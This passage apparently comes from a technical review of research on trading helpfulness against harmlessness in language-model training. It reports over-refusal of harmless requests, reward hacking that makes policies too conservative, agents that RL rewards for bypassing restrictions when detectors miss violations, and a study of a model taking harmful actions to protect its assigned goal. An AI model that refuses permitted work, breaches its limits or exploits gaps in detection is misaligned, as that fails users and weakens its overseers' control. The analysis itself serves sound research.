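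### Why harmlessness training seemed to help with helpfulness

Surprisingly, the harmless model did better than the helpful one on all four sets of LLMBar's adversarial pairs (third row), in which the worse response looks helpful but doesn't do what the user asked. It also did better on tests of factual accuracy, staying on topic and following precise instructions. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to deceptive responses.

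The harmless model may just tend to pick the response that looks less helpful, a simpler explanation that fits the results on pairs about as well. A model that reversed every choice of the helpful model would score 77% on the neighbour pairs and 13% on the easy AlpacaEval pairs, close to the harmless model's 74% and 18%. On the other three adversarial sets, reversal would score 59% to 79%, and the harmless model scored 64% to 65%. Picking plainer or less cooperative responses gives the right answer mainly when test designers have made the wrong one attractive, so it shouldn't count as robustness.

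The below-chance results matter for RL whatever their cause. A policy trained on the helpful model's score would be rewarded for looking helpful even when that meant not doing what the user asked, much as some policies are rewarded for length. The mixed model would reward the same mistake, since adding harmlessness data slightly lowered accuracy on the neighbour pairs.

### Shared neurons

Tanwar and Atanasova then looked for the source of the conflict inside the reward models. For each goal, they selected the 10% of neurons (individual units in the network's layers) that were most active on that goal's data. Setting these neurons to zero in the harmless model cut its accuracy on harmlessness tasks by an average of 12 points and slightly raised its accuracy on helpfulness tasks. In the helpful model, the same procedure cut accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness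 tasks by 5.

About half of the selected neurons were the same for both goals, compared with 30% when the researchers drew neurons at random from the same layers. Switching off these shared neurons in the mixed model lowered scores by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while switching off the neurons specific to one goal lowered scores by at most 1.2 points.

Tanwar and Atanasova tested whether the shared neurons help both goals or make them conflict by copying the neurons' activity from each specialist into the mixed model. They gave a score of +1 if the two transplants changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if in opposite directions. On harmlessness tasks, the average was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for randomly chosen neurons. On helpfulness tasks, it was −0.04, compared with +0.09.

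They conclude that the goals compete for the same neurons. The harmlessness result supports this, but the helpfulness result is too close to zero to add much. We would also expect opposite effects if the shared neurons represented how far a response complies with a request, since one specialist rewards compliance and the other penalises it. A good reward model might well use a single measure of compliance for both goals, and giving each goal its own neurons would not determine when compliance should be rewarded.

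Model size also matters here, as it did for Bai and colleagues. On held-out comparisons from the training dataset, the smallest mixed SmolLM2 model was about 6 points less accurate than the specialists were on their own data, but the gap was only about 1 point at 1.7 billion parameters. The GPT-2 models showed no steady trend. On unfamiliar prompts, even the largest mixed SmolLM2 model did less well, scoring 19 points below the harmless model when refusing was better and 30 points below the helpful model when answering was better. All of these reward models are tiny by current standards, and Tanwar and Atanasova didn't train policies on them, so the study doesn't measure how much a chat model would refuse.

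### Adding separately trained changes

Another way to limit the conflict is to train for each goal separately and combine the results afterwards. Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, a different team from the one behind PRISM, did this by adding and subtracting model parameters. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of responses without a reward model. From the same starting model, they trained one version to be helpful and another to be unhelpful by swapping the labels, and did the same for harmlessness. Subtracting the parameters of each "bad" version from those of its "good" counterpart gives a preference vector $\phi$, and the final model is

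$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \eta_{\text{helpful}}\,\phi_{\text{helpful}} + \eta_{\text{harmless}}\,\phi_{\text{harmless}}$$

The developer can change the coefficients $\eta$ in seconds without retraining. Both were 1 in the main experiments, and varying them between −1 and 1 changed helpfulness and harmlessness smoothly.

The table compares the method with four others on Llama-3.1-8B. Reward Soup trains one policy per goal with PPO and averages the policies' parameters. BFPO and "safe-first" are variants of DPO that combine the two goals in one ranking. GPT-4o judged the responses. The benign questions came from TruthfulQA.

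| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Benign questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soup | 5.81 | 8.60 | 18.9% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.94 | 8.44 | 21.2% |
| BFPO | 5.42 | 5.94 | 6.5% |
| DPO, safe-first | 5.60 | 6.53 | 6.7% |
| Preference vectors | 6.09 | 8.04 | 10.1% |

The preference vectors were the most helpful and refused about half as many benign questions as the two PPO methods, but were somewhat less harmless. They may simply trade some harmlessness for helpfulness. In a human evaluation that left out the safe-first method, their responses beat the others' 77.5% of the time on helpfulness but only 52.2% on harmlessness, where both PPO methods did better.

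Liang, Hsu and colleagues hypothesise that the PPO methods refuse so much because of reward hacking, in which over-optimising harmlessness makes answers too conservative. They tested this most closely by building the preference vectors with PPO instead of DPO. Refusals of benign questions rose from 10.1% to 69.8% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 16.4% to 70.7% on a smaller Llama model and from 26.3% to 82.5% on Mistral-7B. The harmlessness score from a trained preference model rose on all three. The helpfulness score rose too on the two Llama models, which suggests that the preference model didn't penalise needless refusals enough.

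This fits the hypothesis but doesn't isolate over-optimisation, because switching from DPO to PPO changes many things at once. Safe RLHF and Reward Soup also use PPO, and they refused only about a fifth of the questions. The PPO-based vectors also varied widely between random seeds. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, was 0.26 for helpfulness and 0.21 for harmlessness, compared with 0.999 for DPO. Adding such noisy vectors to a model could easily damage it even without over-optimisation. A better test would record refusals at intervals during one PPO run and check whether they keep rising after safety has stopped improving.

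### What tips the balance

Researchers disagree about whether helpfulness or harmlessness usually dominates. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) warns that ordinary training on human feedback may overemphasise helpfulness at the expense of safety, while Liang, Hsu and colleagues say Safe RLHF does the opposite. Both claims may be true of different training runs. Training without a separate signal for harm gives a policy little incentive to refuse a request it could satisfy, whereas a strong harm signal can let it earn most of the reward by refusing.

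The effect of the data mixture has the best evidence. Bai and colleagues got a less evasive policy by using more helpfulness prompts. Tanwar and Atanasova used a dataset with nearly three helpfulness comparisons for every harmlessness comparison, which may explain why their mixed models resembled the helpful ones so closely on ordinary requests. They did not vary this ratio, so the connection is only a guess.

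Thresholds and limits let designers choose which reward dominates, to the extent that the scores are accurate. Meta's 0.15 threshold and Safe RLHF's limit $d$ both set how much apparent harm to accept for the sake of a useful answer. But an error in the safety model can undo that choice. If the model scores every mention of a weapon as very harmful, a strict limit will make the policy refuse history questions, even if the limit itself was reasonable.

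There is less evidence about the effect of training length. If Bai and colleagues' diagnosis is right, stopping training sooner would have made the early policies less evasive, but they changed the prompts instead. Longer training could also favour helpfulness, because the harmlessness reward has less influence once nearly every response earns it. That probably depends on whether the helpfulness prompts include sensitive but legitimate questions. If they don't, the reward doesn't penalise refusing such questions, and more training won't correct the habit.

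## Refusing and answering in the most capable chat models

A chat model that is meant to be both helpful and safe can fail in two ways. One is over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request, and the other is harmful compliance, which means giving unsafe help with a harmful one. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, define the two rates as

$$\text{ORR} = P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{harmless request}), \qquad \text{HCR} = P(\text{unsafe answer} \mid \text{harmful request})$$

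A safe answer to a harmful request, such as correcting a false premise, counts as neither error. Al Hasan and Biswas measured the rates of both errors on more than 20 open-weight models. The table shows results for four of them on OR-Bench, a test built around harmless requests that sound harmful.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
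| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

A model can bring harmful compliance to zero by refusing everything, or over-refusal to zero by answering everything, so neither rate means much without the other. DeepSeek-R1-7B has the lowest over-refusal in the table but gives unsafe help with nearly 30% of harmful requests. Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B have about the same rate of harmful compliance, but Llama refuses 14 times as many harmless requests.

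### Better recognition or a different threshold

A developer can reduce over-refusal by making the model less cautious, but the model will then also answer more harmful requests. Making it better at recognising harm can reduce both errors.

A simple model separates the two. Suppose the policy gives every request a suspicion score and refuses when the score is above a threshold $t$. Harmless requests have an average score of 0, harmful ones have an average of $d$, and both kinds follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Then

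$$\text{ORR} = 1 - \Phi(t), \qquad \text{HCR} = \Phi(t - d)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. The separation $d$ measures recognition.

| Separation | Threshold | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 2 | 2.3% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 cuts over-refusal to 2.3% but lets half the harmful requests through. Doubling the separation gets the same over-refusal with hardly any harmful compliance. We can also calculate the separation from the measured rates, using $d = \Phi^{-1}(1-\text{ORR}) + \Phi^{-1}(1-\text{HCR})$. The next table gives $d$ for two families of models on OR-Bench.

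| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.67% | 0.46% | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.26% | 4.36% | 4.5 |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 0.85% | 4.30% | 4.1 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 2.91% | 0.33% | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 5.4 |

Over-refusal fell by two thirds from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B while harmful compliance barely changed, so recognition improved. Llama-3.3-70B refuses far fewer harmless requests than Llama-3.1-8B, but its harmful compliance is about nine times as high. Its separation is almost the same, so most of the change looks like a shift in the refusal threshold. Qwen-2.5-7B has about the same over-refusal as Qwen-1.5-7B and much lower harmful compliance, which is consistent with better recognition. The separations are rough because models' suspicion scores, if models have anything like them, may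 not follow a normal distribution, and because the lowest rates are based on very few errors.

Both of these families changed a lot, at least on OR-Bench, although Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that refusal behaviour is fairly stable within a model family.

They also report almost no correlation between the two errors across models (−0.03), and infer that safety is two-dimensional. This result depends heavily on Airavata-7B, which does badly on both. Without it, the correlation between the paper's OR-Bench rates is about −0.38, which hints at the familiar trade-off but could be chance with so few models. Even a true correlation of zero would not show that developers can lower one error without raising the other. Models differ in how well they recognise harmful requests as well as in their threshold for refusing, and poor recognition raises both errors, which can hide the trade-off.

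Models refuse some requests because they misread them as harmful. When asked how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program, Llama 2 replied that it could not give instructions for harming any living being, "including a Python process". Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) looked for such failures in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* by rewriting about 2,000 borderline requests five ways each. They found models that accepted one wording and refused a close paraphrase. Such a model is reacting partly to the wording, so it could probably refuse less without helping anyone do harm. But their filter for paraphrases was loose, and some rewrites may have changed what the user was asking for.

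Over-refusal is also much easier to measure than harmful compliance. Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models as judges, whose over-refusal rates correlated at 0.99 across models but whose harmful-compliance rates correlated at only 0.36. On ToxiGen, a set of prompts about demographic groups, one judge put Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. The judges disagreed mostly about partial help and answers with disclaimers. A manual check of 50 disagreements doesn't settle which judge is better, because the reported counts are inconsistent. The human is said to have agreed with one judge in 47 cases and the other in 41, but if the judges gave different labels each time, the human could have agreed with only one of them in each case.

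### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

The threshold model assumes that a policy either answers or refuses. A policy that can also answer in part has a better option when it is unsure. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. (They are a different team from the one behind AMRP.)

OpenAI trained earlier models, including the reasoning model o3, to decide from the prompt whether to comply fully or refuse. This worked badly for dual-use requests, where the same information can serve legitimate or harmful purposes. In one example, two prompts were requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. o3 fully answered the more technically worded prompt and refused the blunter one. GPT-5 declined to give the details in response to the technical version, but referred the user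 to safety standards and offered a checklist of questions for suppliers.

The new method, safe-completion training, has two stages. In the first, the model imitates example responses of three kinds: full answers to harmless requests, general answers that leave out dangerous detail, and refusals that give a short reason and suggest alternatives. In the second, RL gives each response to a safety-related prompt the reward

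$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety, both between 0 and 1. Full compliance with the safety policy earns $s = 1$, a serious violation earns 0 and a minor one earns something in between. The helpfulness score can be high because the response does what the user asked or because it helps indirectly, for example by explaining a refusal well and offering a safer way to reach the user's goal.

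The table applies this to a hypothetical dual-use request. The scores are invented, and the last column shows what an equal-weight average would pay.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with dangerous detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Fuller answer with a minor violation | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
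| General answer without the dangerous detail | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Both rules favour the general answer here, but they treat the extremes differently. Under the average, the dangerous answer scores only slightly below the bare refusal, and raising helpfulness's share of the weight from 50% to 53% would put it above the refusal. Under the product, the dangerous answer scores zero however helpful it is. The bare refusal also scores low, so a policy can't collect most of the reward by refusing everything, which Bai and colleagues' early policies apparently did.

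Refusal training, by contrast, would treat a bare refusal as correct and the careful general answer as a mistake if the prompt counted as unsafe. Llama 2 used either the safety score or the helpfulness score for each response, and Safe RLHF subtracted a penalty for harm, so neither made the value of helpfulness depend smoothly on safety.

Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness while strictly following the policy, but the product of the two scores doesn't strictly enforce the policy. In the table, the answer with a minor violation gets a higher reward than the fully safe refusal with alternatives. With a helpfulness of 0.9, it would also outscore the general answer if its safety score were above 0.78. The safety scale for minor violations and the helpfulness score for indirect help therefore act as hidden weights. If the helpfulness model scored every refusal close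 to zero, training would push the chat model towards minor violations whenever a full answer was unsafe.

A product reward also gives a weak signal when few responses score well on both parts, as happened when Liang and colleagues used one on hard science questions. The imitation stage should reduce this problem, because the policy can already produce safe partial answers when RL starts.

### How it compared with refusal training

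Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise similar models, one with refusal training and one with safe completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, but those models differ in much more than their safety training. They tested the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, generating four responses to each and grading them with a reasoning model.

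In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made responses to dual-use prompts safer. Safety stayed about the same on harmless and malicious prompts overall, but fell slightly on malicious prompts about illegal activity. GPT-5 Thinking scored higher than o3 on safety, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

Helpfulness rose for every kind of prompt. In the controlled pair, the gains on a scale from 1 to 4 were small for harmless and dual-use prompts and more than one point for malicious ones. Only safe responses received a helpfulness score, with a bare refusal scoring 1, general safety advice 2 and concrete alternatives 3. A model that still declines every malicious request can therefore gain a point or two by declining more usefully, which is what the reward encouraged. This helps someone who asked a bad question for an innocent reason, but it is weak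 evidence about over-refusal, for which the small gain on harmless prompts matters more.

The human evaluation is more independent because reviewers didn't see OpenAI's policy. Three to five people compared each pair of responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity.

| Measure | Refusal training | Safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
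| Share rated more helpful than the other | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

Reviewers also called a third fewer responses clearly unsafe in the controlled pair, and half as many for GPT-5 Thinking as for o3.

The remaining failures became milder. The grader judged that 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses to 620 prompts related to biological risk could have done moderate or serious harm, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. In the controlled pair, safety on these prompts was equal and helpfulness rose by about half a point. Biology is hard for refusal training because a student or researcher might also ask most of the risky questions.

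Safe-completion training seems to have improved both sides of the trade-off, at least on OpenAI's own tests, but it is less clear which part of the method was responsible. The controlled comparison replaced the example responses as well as the reward, and OpenAI had rewritten its policy on illegal activity to allow general information that it would previously have refused to give. No run added the two scores instead of multiplying them, so the results don't show how much multiplying them contributed.

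### Opposite rewards for reasoning and answer

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, tried to improve recognition. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Kim and Kumar suspected that this reasoning often only justifies a decision the model has already made. On 1,000 harmful prompts, the four open models they tested rarely considered a harmful line of thought, and when they did, the answer usually became harmful too.

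Their idea was to reward the model for exploring the harmful reading of a request and then answering safely. On harmful prompts, one reward $r_h$ rises with the harmfulness of the reasoning $z$, up to a cap of 0.3, and the other, $r_s$, rises with the safety of the final answer $y$. Both use the same moderation tool, which scores text for harmful content:

$$r_h(z) = \min\big(M(z),\, 0.3\big), \qquad r_s(y) = 1 - M(y)$$

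where $M$ is the highest harm score in any category. Harmless prompts earn a helpfulness reward instead, which is meant to stop the model from refusing everything.

Kim and Kumar first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on the sum $r_h + r_s$, giving every token in a response the same advantage. Answer safety was much easier to learn and soon levelled off. The reasoning kept getting more harmful, and the harmful reasoning spread to harmless prompts, where it made the answers less helpful. Once nearly every response earned the easier reward, the harder one dominated. This is the opposite of training collapsing onto the easiest reward, as has been claimed, and it fits the mathematics of saturated rewards well.

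Kim and Kumar next left out every response whose answer was already fully safe. The reasoning then became less harmful, even though the reward still favoured harmful reasoning. They attribute this to the strong link between reasoning and answer in the starting model, where safe reasoning tends to lead to safe answers. The rewards' scales may also have contributed, since the answer reward's range is more than three times as wide as the reasoning reward's.

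The version that worked computed separate advantages for the two parts of the response, using only $r_h$ for reasoning tokens and only $r_s$ for answer tokens, and normalised each separately. Separate advantages can reinforce harmful reasoning while discouraging the unsafe answer that follows it, which a single advantage can't do. Kim and Kumar also skipped responses whose answer advantage was zero, so the reasoning reward has no effect when all eight answers in a group are equally safe. This probably did much to keep the reasoning reward from dominating. The reasoning became more harmful without escalating uncontrollably, and the answers stayed safe.

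The paper combines safety on adversarial prompts and compliance with harmless ones into a single score, where 1 is perfect.

| Training | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Answer reward only | 0.892 |
| Both rewards, summed over the whole response | 0.910 |
| Both rewards, each on its own part (SEAR) | 0.930 |

An earlier safety-trained model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.909. The score is a quadratic mean of safety and compliance, $\sqrt{(a^2+b^2)/2}$, which favours lopsided results. A model with 100% safety and 80% compliance scores 0.906, slightly more than one with 90% on both, and a model that refuses everything scores 0.71. By itself, a gain of two to four points is therefore weak evidence of less over-refusal. Each model was also an average of the parameters from four training runs, so the scores don't show how much single runs vary.

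Exploring harmful readings also may not have caused the improvement. Kim and Kumar didn't train a model with separate rewards for a different kind of exploration, such as listing innocent reasons for a request, and they say that something else might work better. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw nearly the opposite lesson about reasoning in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*. They found that small open reasoning models became less safe once reasoning was switched on, and trained them to decide on safety before reasoning starts.

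### What developers report for their newest models

Nearly all public figures for the strongest commercial models come from their developers, who publish them in system cards or model cards. These documents accompany a release and describe the model's tests and risks. The table gives recent results in the developers' terms, each compared with another model from the same company.

| Model and test | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
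|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, single questions | Slightly fewer harmless responses than Opus 5 | Rarely refused |
| Claude Opus 5.5, security tasks as an agent | Refused least of the models tested | Helped most of the models tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5, security tasks in Claude Code | Refused much more reliably than by Sonnet 4.6 | Refused more often than by Sonnet 4.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, difficult conversations | Handled more safely than by GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 | Refused less often |
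| Gemini 3.1 Pro, automated tests | Consistent with Gemini 3.0 Pro | Unjustified refusals "low" |

The two Claude rows on security tasks look like shifts in the threshold for refusing, in opposite directions. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model helped with harmless and dual-use security work at the highest rate of any model tested and refused malicious requests at the lowest. Anthropic had reported the reverse for Sonnet 5, with more refusals of malicious requests and less help with legitimate work. Both models may also have become better at telling malicious requests from harmless ones, but we can't tell without the actual numbers, because one type of error rose as the other fell.

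OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than the two earlier models and is also less likely to refuse harmless ones or add needless warnings. If that holds outside OpenAI's tests, a change in the refusal threshold can't explain both improvements. Better recognition of harmful requests could explain them, and so could better partial answers, since the main safety measure counts any response that the policy allows.

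The Google figures are the least informative. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* covers an older model than the other two companies' cards. It gives changes from Gemini 3.0 Pro, such as 0.10 percentage points on text safety, instead of absolute rates. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page describes the unjustified-refusals test as measuring the ability to respond to borderline prompts "while remaining safe". A score that covers both could stay the same if unjustified refusals fell and unsafe answers rose, or the reverse.

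These results can't be used to rank the companies, because each developer writes its own policy, chooses its own prompts and trains or selects its own graders. OpenAI built its tests from conversations that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use and that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable. Even a single model's refusal rate depends heavily on the prompts. In Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, Llama-3-8B refused 2.8% of harmless prompts on one benchmark, 4.2% on another, 11.1% on OR-Bench and 17.1% on ToxiGen.

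A single company's tests also change over time. *Section 8*, a summary of part of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a harmless-response rate of 97.84%, 1.4 points below Claude Opus 4.6. It also reports that the tests had gained a category on illegal and controlled substances, so any difference between 97.84% and a figure from an older card would partly reflect the change in questions.

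### Whether the trade-off is shrinking

Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of harmful requests, compared with 97.27% for Opus 4. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on a later card, gives 99.78% for Opus 4.5 but reports that refusals of harmless requests on sensitive topics rose from 0.13% to 0.23%.

On those two rates alone, Opus 4.5 seems to have become safer by refusing more. The threshold model suggests that recognition also improved, since separation rose from about 5.3 to 5.7 if the tests are comparable, while the threshold moved towards refusing. With its improved recognition and the old threshold, Opus 4.5 could have kept over-refusal at 0.13% and still reduced harmful compliance to about 0.4%, from 1.24% for Opus 4.1. Anthropic's later results are consistent with further improvement on simple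 requests, as it reported that Opus 5 kept high harmless-response rates with some of the lowest over-refusal of any recent model.

For ordinary requests, the trade-off has probably shrunk a great deal. When both error rates are well below 1%, neither can fall much further at the other's expense. OpenAI says it introduced harder tests because its older ones had become relatively saturated.

The Claude results on security tasks suggest that dual-use requests still force a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. More capable models may make this trade-off worse, because their detailed answers about software flaws are more useful to both defenders and attackers. Better recognition of harmful requests helps only to a limited extent when a harmless user and a malicious one send the same words. A partial answer helps, but if the harmless user needs the dangerous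 detail, the model must either withhold it from that user or risk giving it to the malicious one.

### Filters outside the model

Developers supplement the model's own refusals with other safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes three layers: refusals that the model learns in training, classifiers that check for misuse while the system is running, and later detection of abusive accounts. The classifiers are separate models that can block a request or response.

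Filters can reduce harmful compliance without changing the policy's rewards, but they also add refusals. Suppose a model over-refuses 0.2% of harmless requests and gives unsafe help with 3% of harmful ones. A filter that blocks 90% of the unsafe answers and 1% of answers to harmless requests would cut harmful compliance to 0.3% and raise refusals of harmless requests to about 1.2%. Users would then see about six times as many of these refusals as the model alone produces. OpenAI's main tests of Astra and Anthropic's security tests of Opus 5.5 both left out these system-level safeguards.

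Anthropic acknowledges this drawback. For Opus 5.5, it temporarily chose a wider safety margin against misuse of the model's security skills while it works to reduce its classifiers' false positives. Anthropic says the filters on the newer Claude Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on Fable 5.1 and block fewer requests unnecessarily (Goel, *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*, November 2026). These are again the company's own claims.

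Filters also let a developer set different thresholds for different people. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), the two products are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is generally available, while Mythos is for approved users and has safeguards designed to allow work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. OpenAI trained Astra itself to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as high risk.

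Knowing who is asking gives the system information that the prompt doesn't contain. A vetted security researcher and a stranger can send identical requests and get different answers, so these programmes may reduce both errors in cases where reading the prompt more carefully could not. They disadvantage legitimate users who can't or won't go through the approval process, and anyone the developer wrongly flags.

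## Completing the task and staying within limits in agents

An agent is a model that takes many steps, such as reading files, running code and sending messages, before anyone scores the result. Developers usually score the task with a test at the end, such as checking whether a program now works. They also want the agent to stay within limits, such as using only the systems the user has authorised. A grader can read a chat response in full, but an agent's breach of a limit may be one step among hundreds, and often no reward covers it.

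Training can still encourage a breach that no reward scores, because under the covariance law any behaviour that tends to occur with high total reward becomes more common. Suppose agents that bypass a restriction pass the final test 60% of the time, and agents that respect it pass 40% of the time. A reward for passing then teaches agents to bypass the restriction. Basic GRPO gives every step of a successful attempt the same credit, including the breach.

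A penalty for breaching a limit helps only if breaches occur in training and somebody detects them. If one run in 1,000 contains a breach, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 runs contain one, and the other groups give no signal about the limit.

### How large a penalty must be

*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from training agents to care for people with dementia. One run earns the maximum goal reward of 8 but commits a serious safety violation. Another run is safe and earns 5. If developers subtract a penalty $\lambda$ for a violation, the unsafe run's total is $8 - \lambda$, so the safe run scores higher only if $\lambda$ exceeds 3.

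If the detector catches only a fraction $q$ of violations, the unsafe run loses $q\lambda$ on average. The safe run has the higher average total when

$$8 - q\lambda < 5, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda > \frac{3}{q}$$

With one violation in four detected, the penalty must exceed 12.

| Penalty | Unsafe run, every violation detected | Unsafe run, one in four detected | Safe run |
|---|---|---|---|
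| 0 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 6.75 | 5 |
| 12 | −4 | 5 | 5 |
| 16 | −8 | 4 | 5 |

Song and colleagues used a penalty of 5 when they trained with GRPO. That is large enough to reverse the order if the detector catches every violation, but far too small if it catches only one in four.

A larger penalty also takes more reward from safe runs that are flagged by mistake. If the detector flags a fraction $f$ of safe runs, the penalty must exceed $3/(q - f)$. With $q = 0.25$ and $f = 0.1$, this threshold is 20, and a penalty of that size lowers the safe run's average reward from 5 to 3. The agent may then learn to avoid anything that resembles a violation, as over-cautious chat models do.

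Under GRPO, there may be no penalty large enough to stop training from reinforcing violations. Suppose a group has one unsafe run that scores 8 and nine safe runs that each score 5. If the detector misses the violation, the unsafe run's advantage is +3. If the detector catches it, the advantage is −3 whether the penalty is 5 or 500, because GRPO divides by a standard deviation that grows with the penalty. If the detector catches one violation in four, the average advantage is +1.5, so training still reinforces the violation. The detector would have to catch more than half of violations to reverse this. Varying the safe runs' scores weakens the effect, but if their standard deviation is 2, the average advantage is still slightly positive however large the penalty. Without the division, any penalty above 12 would make the average advantage negative at the same detection rate.

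Song and colleagues raise the example of 8 against 5 as an objection to GDPO, which normalises safety as one of five rewards. Whether the objection holds also depends on the spread of each reward and on the other three rewards. If one run in ten has a violation, a safe run's normalised safety score is 3.33 higher than the unsafe run's. If the goal reward has a spread of 2, a lead of 3 points is worth only 1.5 after normalisation. The unsafe run would then score higher overall only if it also led across the other three rewards, which is possible because runs that achieve the goal may well score highly on those too.

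### A veto for unsafe runs

Song and colleagues' own method, T²-GRPO, takes safety out of the sum. It gives each run or turn an advantage of

$$A = \begin{cases} A^{\text{perf}} & \text{if the run has no violation} \\ -16 & \text{if it has one} \end{cases}$$

where $A^{\text{perf}}$ adds up the run's ranks within its group on five measures of performance. Each rank goes from −1 for the worst to +1 for the best, so $A^{\text{perf}}$ always lies between −5 and 5. As with a conditioned reward, a run gets credit for performance only if it is safe.

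The veto is stronger than a penalty inside the sum because it comes after normalisation, which therefore can't cancel it. Its effect still depends on how often the detector catches violations. If it catches one in four, a violating run that would otherwise rank first on everything has an average advantage of $0.75 \times 5 - 0.25 \times 16 = -0.25$, so training only slightly discourages it.

The experiment trained Qwen3.5-9B to talk to a simulated patient for up to ten turns while trying to complete a care task, such as giving medicine. A larger model judged whether each conversation achieved its goal, treated the patient well and left them in a good state. At each turn, the simulator gave rewards for reducing the patient's distress and resistance. A separate safety check tested for serious violations, such as agreeing that a patient could take a second dose. The table gives results on 200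 new scenarios, judged by a model from a different developer.

| Training | Caregiving quality (0 to 1) | Conversations with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.47 | 22.4% |
| Imitation of example conversations | 0.57 | 14.1% |
| GRPO | 0.67 | 11.5% |
| GDPO | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| GDPO with the veto | 0.72 | 2.8% |
| T²-GRPO without the veto | 0.82 | 6.8% |
| T²-GRPO | 0.82 | 2.1% |

Every RL run, even with plain GRPO, improved both quality and safety over the imitation model it started from, so the task rewards did not dominate the outcome. Good care and safe care overlap a great deal, so many responses that helped the patient probably also avoided violations.

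The veto removed most of the remaining violations. Adding it to GDPO lowered quality by 0.02, but adding it to the rest of T²-GRPO did not lower quality. However, Song and colleagues also raised the penalty from 5 to 16 when they changed how it entered the advantage. They matched the methods on data, judge and compute, but without a run that used a larger penalty inside the sum, we can't tell how much the veto itself contributed.

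Detection was also easier than it would be for most agents, because everything the caregiver did was in the conversation, where the judge could read it. An agent that uses software can act in places a judge doesn't see, and its account of its work may be incomplete.

### How one model weighs goals against harms

A soft penalty subtracts reward for harm, so a valuable enough goal can outweigh it. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tested whether an already trained model's choices follow this pattern. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an older open model, without further training. They paired 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 conflicts in which the model could preserve its assigned goal only by doing the harm.

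In the simplest version, the model answers with one letter for the harmful action or another for refusing. Jaipersaud and Creager read the logits of the two letters and take the difference:

$$d = z_{\text{harm}} - z_{\text{refuse}}, \qquad P(\text{harm}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

They average $d$ over different wordings and over both orders of the options. In separate prompts, they asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms was more severe, then used the answers to place every goal on a scale of importance $G$ and every harm on a scale of severity $H$. They predicted the choice in each conflict from

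$$d \approx \alpha + \beta_G\, G - \beta_H\, H$$

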